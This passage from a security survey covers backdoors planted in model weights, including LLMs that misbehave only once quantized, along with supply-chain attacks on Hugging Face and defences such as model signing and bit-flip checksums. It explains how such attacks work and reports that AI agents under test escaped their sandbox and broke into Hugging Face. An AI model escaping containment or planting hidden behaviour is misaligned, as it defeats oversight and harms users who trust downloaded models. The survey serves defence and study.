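A model can also pass the buyer's tests and lose its accuracy afterwards. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained image classifiers that work at 32 bits and fail once the user quantizes them. At each training step, they calculated the network's loss both as it stood and after rounding the weights:

L = loss(f) + λ × Σ (5 − loss(Q_b))²

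Here f is the 32-bit network, Q_b is the same network with b-bit weights, and the sum covers several values of b. The first term keeps the 32-bit network accurate. The second pushes the loss of each quantized version towards 5, which corresponds to a probability below 1% for the correct category.

| Network | Images | Normal model, 32 bits | Normal model, 8 bits | Altered model, 32 bits | Altered model, 8 bits |
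|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 10.0% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 84.7% | 82.5% | 19.4% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 57.5% | 57.4% | 56.8% | 8.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | Tiny ImageNet | 42.4% | 41.7% | 42.6% | 2.8% |

This didn't happen by accident. When the researchers added random noise of similar size to normal networks, quantization reduced accuracy by at most 13%.

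If a tampered network loses accuracy when it is quantized, the user might blame the quantization, at least when it leaves very few bits per weight. Quantizing an untampered MobileNetV2 to 4 bits reduced its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 42.4% to 2.0%. At 8 bits, untampered networks lose almost no accuracy, so a collapse would look suspicious to anyone who tested the quantized version.

The attacker can make the damage less obvious by confining it to one category. One altered ResNet18 recognised 98.9% of the CIFAR-10 images in the target category before conversion to 8 bits and none afterwards. Its accuracy on the other nine categories after conversion was 92.4%. At 4 bits the damage spread to those categories, and accuracy on them fell to 12.1%.

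The attack assumes that the attacker knows the training data. Retraining the whole network removed the attack's effects, but retraining only the last layer did not.

### Language models that change when quantized

Language models are so large that many users can run them only in quantized form, which makes them a more attractive target. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) produced models that behaved well at full precision and badly after quantization. They did not train both versions at once.

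The attack relies on rounding. With a quantization step of 0.002, every weight between 0.049 and 0.051 becomes the integer 25. Moving a weight within that range changes the full-precision model but not the quantized one. The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves, then works out the range in which each of its weights rounds to the same integer. A second round of training teaches the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range, so the quantized model is guaranteed to keep the bad behaviour.

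The common methods they attacked use unequal steps. Each divides the weights into blocks, scales a block by its largest weight s, and rounds each scaled weight to the nearest value in a fixed list α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on. A weight that rounds to αⱼ can move anywhere in the range

s × (αⱼ₋₁ + αⱼ)/2 < w < s × (αⱼ + αⱼ₊₁)/2

as long as the largest weight in the block stays fixed. If a block contains one very large weight, s is large and the ranges are wide, which leaves the attacker more room. This helps to explain why the attack made a bigger difference to Phi-2, a model with many large weights, than to StarCoder 1B.

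This calculation doesn't work for the most popular GGUF formats, which choose the scale from many weights together, so moving one weight can affect how the others round. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) instead estimated a range for each weight from its rounding error. Some weights may still round differently, but enough round as before for the attack to work. One altered Llama 3.1 8B misbehaved in all nine formats tested.

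In the table, "secure code" is the share of generated programs in which an automated checker found no vulnerability, and "refusals" is the share of harmless requests that the model declined.

| Model | Measure | Original | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 3B | Secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| Phi-2 | Secure code | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
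| Gemma 2B | Refusals | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
| Gemma 2B | Answers naming McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GGUF | Secure code | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GGUF | Refusals | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GGUF | Answers naming McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% |

A user would soon notice a model that refuses a quarter of harmless requests or keeps mentioning McDonald's, but insecure code is harder to spot. The quantized StarCoder 3B solved 19.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, compared with 20.2% for the original model at full precision. HumanEval checks only whether programs work, so a user could detect the problem only by testing the quantized model for security. At full precision, the altered models write safer code than the originals in most cases, which could attract users who care about security.

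An attacker can also alter a model's weights so that its safety training fails only after quantization. In *Mind the Gap*, attempts to obtain harmful answers from an altered Llama 3.2 3B never succeeded at full precision, but 75% succeeded after 4-bit quantization. Against the original model at full precision, 10.3% succeeded.

Volunteers often quantize popular models to GGUF and upload the results, so they could create and distribute the harmful version without knowing it. *Mind the Gap* counted more than 70,000 shared models in these formats and over 100 million downloads, but it doesn't report any attack outside the laboratory.

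Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization can undo the attack by pushing many of them out of their ranges. On the 8-bit Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5% without reducing the HumanEval score, but a standard deviation of 0.01 cut that score from 43.6% to 13.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough and 0.001 did noticeable harm, so users would have to find the right level for each model. Egashira and colleagues recommend above all that users and model hubs test the quantized version, since people run that version.

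*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) proposes a different training method for these attacks, used both to plant the harmful behaviour and to remove it from the full-precision model. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the attacks to agents, which use software tools on a user's behalf. Earlier studies had covered only classification and ordinary text.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that leaves the main model untouched. The attacker publishes only a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that users combine with a model to specialise it. The attacker doesn't need to know how the victim will quantize the combined model. A user who checked that the main model was genuine would still be exposed.

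### What inspection of the weights has found

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin argue that no tool will ever detect every backdoor in an arbitrary network. They compare the problem to receiving a compiled program from an untrusted supplier, where scanners can recognise known kinds of malicious code but not everything someone might write. A network can compute almost any function, and an attacker can change any of its millions of weights. They accept that for any single backdoored network, some test would reveal the backdoor. They suggest that the supplier should instead prove mathematically that it trained the model as agreed, though this is not yet practical for large networks.

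Their own experiments partly support this view. Detectors and repairs designed for poisoned models often failed on the hand-edited ones, and a statistical check of the weights did not reliably identify them. After pruning, which removes parts of the network that ordinary images barely activate, the trigger still worked on at least 81% of images.

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) tested 12 common backdoor attacks against 17 defences. Defences that examine the weights could mitigate even attacks designed to look normal in the images and in the network's internal signals. They then built a new attack that resisted these defences as well. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an image backdoor that kept a high success rate under every defence tested, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. The unaltered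 network sometimes misclassified the triggered images too, so the edited weights account for only part of that success.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (November 2026) changed about 5,600 of the 2.8 billion weights (0.0002%) in the language model Phi-2 to make it print a fixed marker word in response to a trigger. This took 332 seconds. The altered model's most likely next word matched the original's on all eight ordinary prompts tested, but Tanveer acknowledges that eight prompts are far too few to show that the model is otherwise unchanged. Altering the much smaller GPT-2 noticeably changed its ordinary predictions.

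Tanveer also built a scanner and tested it on 22 model files. It identified four of the five backdoored files, but labelled the fifth, along with all 17 clean ones, as suspicious. It could therefore help an investigator who already doubts a file, but a buyer who accepted only cleared files would have rejected all 22. A checksum supplied with a malicious file wouldn't help the buyer either, because it shows only that the file arrived unchanged.

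Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, had more success with backdoors planted by retraining. His method reads the weights without running the model and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase. The overall ranking failed on eight models trained to resist the method, although the trigger still came first in at least one part of each. Both designs he tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, have fewer than 400 million weights, so it is unclear whether the method works on the far larger models that most people download.

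## Gaining write access to published models, and signing as the answer

To spread an altered model widely, an attacker has to get people to download it instead of the original. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded theirs to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name, which careful users could notice. An attacker with write access to the real account could upload altered weights under the correct name, and they would reach everyone whose software fetches the model automatically.

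Between 2023 and 2025, three security companies documented weaknesses that could have given an attacker write access to published models, or something close to it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. None of the published accounts describes anyone altering the weights of someone else's model.

### Access tokens left in public code

A program that uploads files to Hugging Face identifies itself with an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish code that contains their token. In November 2023, the company Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for such tokens and found 1,681 that still worked, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*).

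Of these tokens, 655 let the holder change files as well as read them, and 77 of those gave write access to an organisation's files. The organisations included the publishers of Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, language models with millions of downloads. Anyone who stole the tokens for these accounts could have replaced the models' weights without breaking into any system. Lasso demonstrated this access by creating a new model repository called "test" in Meta's account, and reports no change to any existing model.

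The tokens also gave access to more than ten thousand private models. An attacker who copied one of these would have the exact weights that most searches for harmful bit flips require.

Lasso published its findings on 4 December 2023, after warning the token holders. Many organisations revoked their tokens the same day. Hugging Face fixed a related flaw that had let an outdated type of token read private models. Programmers could still leak new tokens, and Lanyado recommended that Hugging Face scan continuously for exposed tokens and revoke them, as GitHub does with its own.

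Replacing a file would leave a trace, because a model repository keeps a version history. However, many programs fetch the latest version, so they could load the altered weights before anyone checked the history.

### A conversion service that loaded untrusted files

Hugging Face ran a service that converted older PyTorch files to Safetensors, because the older files could run malicious code. Any user could ask it to convert any public model. An official bot then sent the new file to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if the owner accepts it.

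The service had to load the old file to convert it, so a malicious file could run code on the service. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment*, a review of the Safetensors library, listed this weakness in the PyTorch conversion tool in March 2023. On 21 February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* that it affected the live service.

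An attacker who controlled the service could have used the bot's name to send altered weights to any repository, or tampered with every model other people submitted. HiddenLayer ran its own code on the live service but did not take the bot's credentials. It used only an imitation of the service to test whether a takeover would last.

Unlike a thief with a write token, the attacker would have needed the owner to accept the change. But owners trusted the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions. The only pull request accepted for one of Google's image classifiers, which had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, came from the bot. An owner can't judge a file of weights by looking at it. Conversion should leave every weight unchanged, so a program could check the new file against the old one, but only if someone thought to run it.

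HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that Google model. It could not rule out that someone had misused the service earlier, and it urged owners to check their repositories. It had warned Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could shut down the service or add safeguards, but the post does not describe a fix.

### Names that anyone could register again

Programs usually request a model by its publisher's name followed by the model's name. When a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name and upload a model under the old address. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, Palo Alto Networks, 3 September 2025) showed that large cloud services still offered models from deleted accounts.

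If a publisher deletes its account, programs that need the model stop working, so users have a warning. The danger is harder to notice when the publisher moves its models to a new account before deleting the old one, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one and programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops, and the same request fetches the attacker's model.

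Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned names and uploaded their own models, which Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry then deployed. These models contained code that gave the researchers access to the environment running them. They removed the code after the demonstration. They also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models by names someone could reclaim, and vulnerable entries on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models.

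The researchers replaced the whole model at the address and didn't alter anyone else's weights. An attacker using this method can't change the original weights, but replacing the model has the same effect for a user who relies on its name.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano write that the wider risk remains, and advise developers to keep their own checked copies of important models or to request a particular version by its commit identifier. That identifier is computed from the repository's contents, so an attacker who only takes over the name can't supply different files under the same identifier. Using a commit identifier protects users only if the version they chose was sound.

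### What the July 2026 break-in reached

Exposed credentials were still easy to find nearly three years after Lasso's search. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit security flaws when some of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access.

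The agents also exploited flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. They ran code on 41 production workers, gained full control of at least one production machine and obtained administrator-level access to one cluster. They downloaded four private code repositories and modified a private source repository, but nobody merged or released that change. OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes no change to the weights of a hosted model.

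Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models". The company published this a few days after the intrusion, before it had finished assessing the effects on customers' data. It made a stronger statement about its software, saying it had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. According to Dubach (2026), Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that shipped, but this doesn't mean that the agents lacked write access.

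*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what the agents did and why. Its scope did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's report, so it is not an independent check of the hosted models. It offers some indirect reassurance, because the agents seemed mainly interested in learning how their test was scored, and altering published weights would have done little to help them.

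Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. The available evidence suggests the hosted weights were unharmed, but most of it comes from the two companies involved.

### Files that run code and files with wrong numbers

A downloaded model file can run harmful code on the computer that loads it, or it can contain a model that gives bad answers. A file in the older pickle format consists of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can include commands unrelated to the model, whose weights may be perfectly good. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a PyTorch model on Hugging Face that tried to connect to a remote computer and give it control of the user's machine.

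Safetensors files hold no code, which prevents attacks that run code when a model is loaded, but the format can't protect users who run other files from the same repository. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* describes a repository with over 200,000 downloads whose instructions included running a script. This script, rather than the weights, fetched and ran malicious commands.

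Safetensors also does not check whether the weights are correct. Trail of Bits noted in its 2023 review that the library does not check for exceptional values, a term that usually covers infinity and "not a number". Such a check would catch only crude damage, because most backdoor edits leave the weights as ordinary numbers.

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) point out in *Model-as-a-Trojan* that a model can be safe to load and still harmful to run. Neither Safetensors nor scanners that look for malicious code protect against harmful behaviour stored in the weights, because it is not code. Google (2025) calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights" and recommends signing it, so that users can at least confirm where it came from and that nobody has changed it.

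### How signing works

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard method developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It works with any file format and involves four steps:

1. The publisher runs every file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing one bit of one weight produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same one.
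2. The signing program lists the files and their hashes. The list can cover the weights, the configuration files, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and even datasets.
3. The program signs the whole list with a private key, which only the publisher holds, and stores the result in a separate signature file. The model's own files do not change.
4. Before loading the model, the user's program hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list. It also uses the publisher's public key to check that the publisher signed that list.

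Hashes published without a signature give little protection against someone with write access, who could replace the weights and the hashes together. A signature prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't have the private key.

| What the attacker changes | What the user's check finds |
|---|---|
| One weight | The file's hash differs from the one in the list |
| One weight and its hash in the list | The signature does not match the list |
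| The weights, the list and the signature, using the attacker's own key | The signature is valid, but the signer is not the publisher |
| The publisher's model before it is signed | Nothing |

An attacker can sign with their own key and fool a user who checks only that a signature exists, so the user has to know whose signature to expect. Signing the list as a whole also stops an attacker from combining files from different releases, even if the publisher signed both.

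A publisher can sign a model with its own long-term key, a certificate, or the Sigstore service, which creates a key during signing and ties the signature to an identity such as an email address. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a public log of these signatures. A publisher that watches the log could notice a signature that someone else made in its name. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to check that a particular IBM email address signed its Granite models.

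### What signing would have changed

If Meta had signed Llama 2 and kept the key away from Hugging Face, a thief with one of the exposed tokens could still have replaced the weights. But the new files would have failed verification, and anyone who checked would have refused to load them. Signing would also have helped against reused names, because the new owner of an abandoned account can sign a model, but not as the previous owner.

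Signing would have been less useful against the conversion service, because converted files have to be signed again, and a publisher who trusted the bot might have accepted and signed altered weights.

After the July break-in, signatures would also have let users check hosted models themselves instead of relying on Hugging Face's statement. Anyone with the publisher's public key could have verified a downloaded copy, even if an intruder had full control of the site, as long as the intruder did not also have the signing key.

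### Adoption since 2025

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first full version of the signing program on 4 April 2025, and the formal OpenSSF specification followed on 25 June. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work. An industry coalition published further guidance on signing machine-learning files that November, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

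NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that NGC was the first major model hub to do so. Users can see which models are signed, and can download the signatures and NVIDIA's certificate to check them.

OpenSSF reports that Kaggle has integrated the standard too. A prototype there signs models automatically during upload, so publishers don't have to learn a new procedure. Automatic signing may weaken the protection, because an attacker who could upload files from a publisher's account might get them signed as well. That depends on how the site confirms the publisher's identity before signing.

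Several suppliers still treat signing as unfinished. IBM calls it an experimental feature that may change in incompatible ways, and Red Hat's *Model Transparency* offers the program as a technology preview. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was still labeled "alpha" when it was released in October, six months after version 1.0. These labels suggest that large companies are willing to use signing, but they are weak evidence that ordinary users verify what they download.

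The benefit of signing depends on verification. If a user's software also accepts unsigned models, an attacker with write access can delete the signature file and upload any model. An organisation is much better protected if its systems refuse to load any model without a valid signature from an expected publisher.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature identifies the publisher and shows that the files have not changed since signing, but it does not show that the model was sound when it was signed. If an attacker poisoned the training data, or edited the weights on the publisher's machines before signing, the signature would be valid for the harmful version. A dishonest publisher can also sign a backdoored model. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed their edited GPT-J, and the signature would have correctly shown that it came from "EleuterAI".

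Signing also doesn't stop attacks that take effect when a model is quantized. If a publisher signed one of the models that Egashira and colleagues altered, the signature would be valid, but a user who quantized the model would still create the harmful version. An adapter, or a version quantized by a volunteer, needs its own signature, which would show only who made it.

A signature check also applies only at the moment a program reads the file. If a server verifies a model and copies it to the GPU, and Rowhammer later flips a bit of a weight in the GPU's memory, the model computes with the altered weight even though the file on disk still matches its signature.

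Damage to a cached file in main memory is a partial exception. The operating system keeps supplying the corrupted copy, so a server that verified the model again at its next restart would probably find that the hash didn't match. Until then, detecting the change would require checking the weights while the model was running.

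## Detecting and repairing altered weights in a running model

A server can check a model's weights while it runs by computing a short summary of them and comparing it with one stored when the model was known to be sound. Standard data checks would work, but repeating them for every answer would be slow. Researchers have therefore designed networks that better tolerate flipped bits, and faster checks based on the patterns of known attacks. They tested most of these defences on small image classifiers, and several did much worse against an attacker who knew how they worked.

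### A checksum for each group of weights

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, first looked at which bits the progressive bit search flips. In 100 attacks of ten flips each, every flip in an 8-bit ResNet-20 hit the top bit of a weight, as did 91% of those in ResNet-18. Such a flip changes the stored integer by 128. RADAR therefore divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up the integers in each group, and keeps only the two bits of the sum worth 128 and 256.

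As an invented example, take a group of four weights.

| Case | Stored integers | Sum | Bit worth 256 | Bit worth 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 25, -50, 40, 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| One top bit flipped | -103, -50, 40, 10 | -103 | 1 | 1 |
| Two top bits flipped in opposite directions | -103, 78, 40, 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The check catches the single flip. With two flips, one subtracts 128 and the other adds it back, so the check passes although both weights are badly wrong. To prevent this, RADAR uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them. If the key reverses the second weight, the undamaged sum is 25 + 50 + 40 + 10 = 125, and the two flips change it to -131. This changes the bit worth 256 from 0 to 1, so the check detects the flips. RADAR also builds each group from weights that lie far apart in the layer, at a secret spacing.

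On ResNet-18, with 512 weights per group, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 flips out of 10. The stored bits took up 5.6 kilobytes, and the check added 1.83% to the running time on a simulated processor. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard way of detecting errors in data, would have needed 36.4 kilobytes and added nearly 10%.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the checksum but not the key or the spacing, and RADAR detected about as many flips as before. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) assumed an attacker who knew the complete configuration. That attacker needed only two bit changes to ruin each of three language models without triggering the check. RADAR's protection therefore depends on keeping its settings secret.

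Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, replaced the sum with an 8-bit hash of a whole layer. The method takes the weights one at a time and updates the hash at each step:

h_i = T(h_(i-1) ⊕ x_i)

Here x_i is the i-th weight, ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, and T is a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. No number appears twice in T, so a change to one weight always changes the final hash. If several weights change, their effects cancel about one time in 256.

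To save time, HASHTAG checks only the layers it ranks as most vulnerable. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the progressive bit search attack 50 times on each of six image classifiers. By checking one to five layers, HASHTAG detected every attack and raised no false alarms. The check took at most 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1% of the network's running time on a small GPU.

The attacker in these tests knew the hash algorithm and which layers it covered but still used the ordinary search, so the 100% detection rate is weak evidence of how HASHTAG would perform against an attack designed to evade it. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) argue in *NeuroPots* that checking a few preselected layers is not enough, because the attacker's choice of bits depends on the sample images. In three attacks on a ResNet-20, no layer received a bit flip every time. Hashing every layer would close this gap. The check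 would take longer, but at 257 bytes per layer, even the 53 layers of MobileNetV2 would need only about 14 kilobytes.

Both methods need a safe place for the stored values, such as the small memory on the processor chip. Neither would detect an attack on library code like the one in GPUBreach, because it leaves the weights unchanged. *BitShield* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the existing defences it examined could not protect models compiled into standalone programs.

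### Limiting weights and signals

Some defences make a flipped bit less harmful instead of looking for it. Hong and colleagues found that capping the signals between layers protected most weights in floating-point classifiers. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) sets these caps automatically, without the training data. It records the largest signal that each layer produces on a few validation images, uses that as the layer's first cap, and then adjusts the caps one layer at a time.

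Capping a signal that is too large still leaves a wrong value in the network. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compares several other ways of handling these signals. One method sets them to zero. Another rescales them, because reducing them all to the same limit would erase the differences between them. A third estimates which bit flip caused the error.

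*Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (2024) limits the network's weights rather than its signals, which have to be limited again for every new input. Each weight passes through a function such as tanh, whose output always lies between -1 and 1. If a bit flip changes a weight from 0.05 to 3,277, the network uses a value of about 1, which is still 20 times too large but far less destructive.

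These studies mainly tested random faults, which are easier to withstand than faults chosen by an attacker. Hong and colleagues' caps still left some weights vulnerable, and caps set too low reduced ordinary accuracy. Limits also do little to protect 8-bit networks, where attackers can do serious damage with values in the normal range.

### Binary weights

In a binary network, every weight is either -1 or +1. A flip can only change one into the other, so a weight has no top bit that matters more than the rest. *RA-BNN* (2021) makes the signals between layers binary as well. In *Aegis* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker needed 40 to 300 times as many flips to ruin a network with binary weights.

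Wang and colleagues tested both designs on eight combinations of network and image dataset. Binary weights alone lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 11.2 percentage points, and RA-BNN lowered it by 1.2 to 6.3. Both designs also require retraining the network from scratch.

Neither design reliably protected against attacks with a more specific aim. With 50 flips, the backdoor attack from *TBT* succeeded on 71.1% of images in an ordinary VGG16 for CIFAR-10, on 90.4% with binary weights and on 82.9% with RA-BNN. In a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-100, however, RA-BNN cut the success rate from 95.8% to 25.5%. Bai and colleagues' attack, which makes a network misclassify one chosen image, succeeded more than 90% of the time against both designs in every combination. Binary weights are therefore useful mainly against an attacker who wants to reduce the whole model's accuracy.

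### Decoy neurons

NeuroPots is designed to draw the attacker to weights that the defender is already watching. A weight's gradient grows with the strength of the signal it multiplies, so Liu and colleagues strengthen the signals from a few chosen units, called honey neurons. A gradient-based search is then likely to select the weights attached to them. The defender checks only those weights, which make up about 0.5% of the total in ResNet-34, and keeps a clean copy of them in protected memory. Checking and repairing them took 0.69 milliseconds, compared with 14 milliseconds to run the network, and required 99 kilobytes of storage.

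Liu and colleagues designed NeuroPots for three attacks: the 2019 search for general damage, the targeted version in *T-BFA*, and DeepHammer, which is limited to one flip per page. They aimed to restore accuracy to within three percentage points of the original, even if the attacker knew the network contained decoys. They excluded attackers who knew where all the decoys were, and concede in a footnote that such an attacker bypasses the defence completely.

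*Crossfire* (2025), which proposes a defence for networks that process graphs, adds that NeuroPots can't confirm that it has fully restored a model, because it doesn't detect changes outside the decoys. Networks trained with the method in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) have fewer fragile weights, so they needed 60% to 80% fewer decoys for the same protection.

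### Early exits

Aegis adds small extra classifiers, called exits, to a network's inner layers without changing the original weights. For each image, it picks a few exits at random and uses the answer from the first one that is confident enough. Altering the network's last layer therefore has no effect on images classified at an earlier exit. Wang and colleagues also train the exits on signals from a deliberately damaged copy of the network.

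They tested Aegis on the same eight combinations, again with 50 flips per attack. ProFlip is a backdoor attack that can alter any layer. The table gives the range of success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, attacker knows the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 64–100% | 10–36% | 27–58% |
| Bai and colleagues | 52–100% | 0.3–20% | 10–61% |
| ProFlip | 77–99% | 16–34% | 26–44% |

Attackers who knew about Aegis did worse than against an unprotected network, but still often succeeded on a third or more of the images. With 500 flips, ProFlip reached a 58.3% success rate on one network even when the attacker didn't know about the defence, though Wang and colleagues consider that many flips unrealistic. They also carried out one attack physically, using Rowhammer to flip ten bits in a ResNet-32. The backdoor's success rate was 77.8% without Aegis and 2.0% with it.

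Aegis lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. It roughly halved the average running time on two small computers, because many images no longer passed through the whole network. However, the extra classifiers enlarged one small ResNet from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes.

*An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024), a university course project, tested the method on handwritten digits. Aegis relies on spreading images evenly across the exits, but these images were so easy that many left through the first few. Training on damaged signals also made three of the four networks less accurate on rotated, blurred or otherwise altered images. Ordinary training on altered images gave better protection against ProFlip in all four.

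### Spreading out the signals in a language model

Liu and Chen make a language model less sensitive to flips in the weights that multiply its outlier activations, by mixing the signals before they reach the weights. A layer multiplies its signals X by its weights W, and the method rewrites that product as

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where Q is a rotation and Qᵀ reverses it. The result is the same, apart from small rounding errors when the new weights are quantized. The developer computes QᵀW once and stores it, while the server applies Q to the signals as the model runs.

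The simplest rotation turns a pair of signals (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). Twelve rounds of this spread one signal over 4,096 places, leaving 1/64 of its original strength in each. An outlier of 500 would become about 7.8 in each place. If no other signals were present, a flip that changes a weight by 0.256 would then shift the sum by 2 instead of 128.

Liu and Chen tested eight language models with 8-bit weights and simulated all the bit flips. Without protection, the progressive bit search needed 2 to 18 flips to push a model's perplexity above 100. With the rotation, six models stayed below that level after 100 flips, and two small ones crossed it after 79 and 99. QuaRot, an earlier rotation designed only to improve quantization, did about as well on the five models whose perplexity stayed below 100 with either rotation.

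The attacker in that test could read the rotated weights but didn't know how the rotation worked. Liu and Chen calculated that an attacker who did know would need between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes to reproduce three failures that a single flip had caused in unprotected models. They caution that some other attack might need fewer. The method also leaves the normalization weights, the quantization steps and the table that turns tokens into numbers unprotected, so an attacker could alter those instead.

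### The cost of checking billions of weights

Liu and Chen measured the overhead of their method and of a RADAR-style checksum on an H200, a large server GPU. The table shows how each affects the time needed to generate one token.

| Model | Time per token, no defence | Added by RADAR | Added by rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 4.3 ms | None | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 ms | 32% | 0.5% |
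| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 ms | 123% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 55.4 ms | 131% | 4.1% |

The checksum added less than 5% to the time the model took to process the prompt, because the GPU had so much other arithmetic to do. Generating a token takes far less arithmetic, but the checksum still has to cover every weight, so a check before each token more than doubled the generation time in the two largest models. Liu and Chen wrote this version of RADAR themselves, and a more efficient program or a dedicated circuit might be faster.

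A server can check the weights once a minute instead of before every token. Based on the figures, one full check of Mistral Nemo takes about 72 milliseconds, so this would use about 0.1% of the GPU's time. The model could give wrong answers for up to a minute, but that may be acceptable for a chatbot.

Checks on the weights also miss damage to the cache of intermediate results. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated flipping each of the 16 bits in cached numbers. Flips at 13 of the 16 positions almost always left the model's text fluent but often changed its content. They added a hash check to vLLM that detected all 120 flips in a test and caused no measurable slowdown. That test handled one request at a time on a machine where the GPU shares its memory with the main processor, so the check would probably slow an ordinary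 server more. The maintainers of vLLM declined the patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

### Repairing the weights

RADAR can repair a model immediately by setting every weight in a damaged group to zero. Most weights are already close to zero, so this usually does less harm than leaving one huge error. After ten bit flips had reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, zeroing raised it to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. The paper's abstract gives the recovered accuracy as "above 69%", which its results table doesn't support.

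Zeroing the groups of weights that contain errors fails when the damage is widespread. Liu and Chen flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits at random in four language models, 1,000 times each. The unprotected models collapsed in at most 3.4% of trials, but RADAR detected errors in so many groups that zeroing them ruined the model every time.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar recommend removing the damaged model and reloading the original weights, which restores full accuracy. Kabakibo and colleagues' timings suggest that reloading takes only seconds for a model of moderate size. The server should check the new copy against a signed hash, because Rowhammer may also have corrupted the cached file in main memory. Reloading doesn't remove the attacker or the weak memory cell, so the attacker can flip the same bit again if the weights return to the same memory location. It is safer to move the model to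 another machine during the investigation.

### Telling an attack from an accident

A fall in accuracy is poor evidence of an attack, because it has many ordinary causes. When Saragih and colleagues rotated, blurred and otherwise altered the test images, the accuracy of an undamaged ResNet-32 fell from 84.6% to 44.3%. Quantization or a faulty conversion can also lower accuracy. Conversely, a backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

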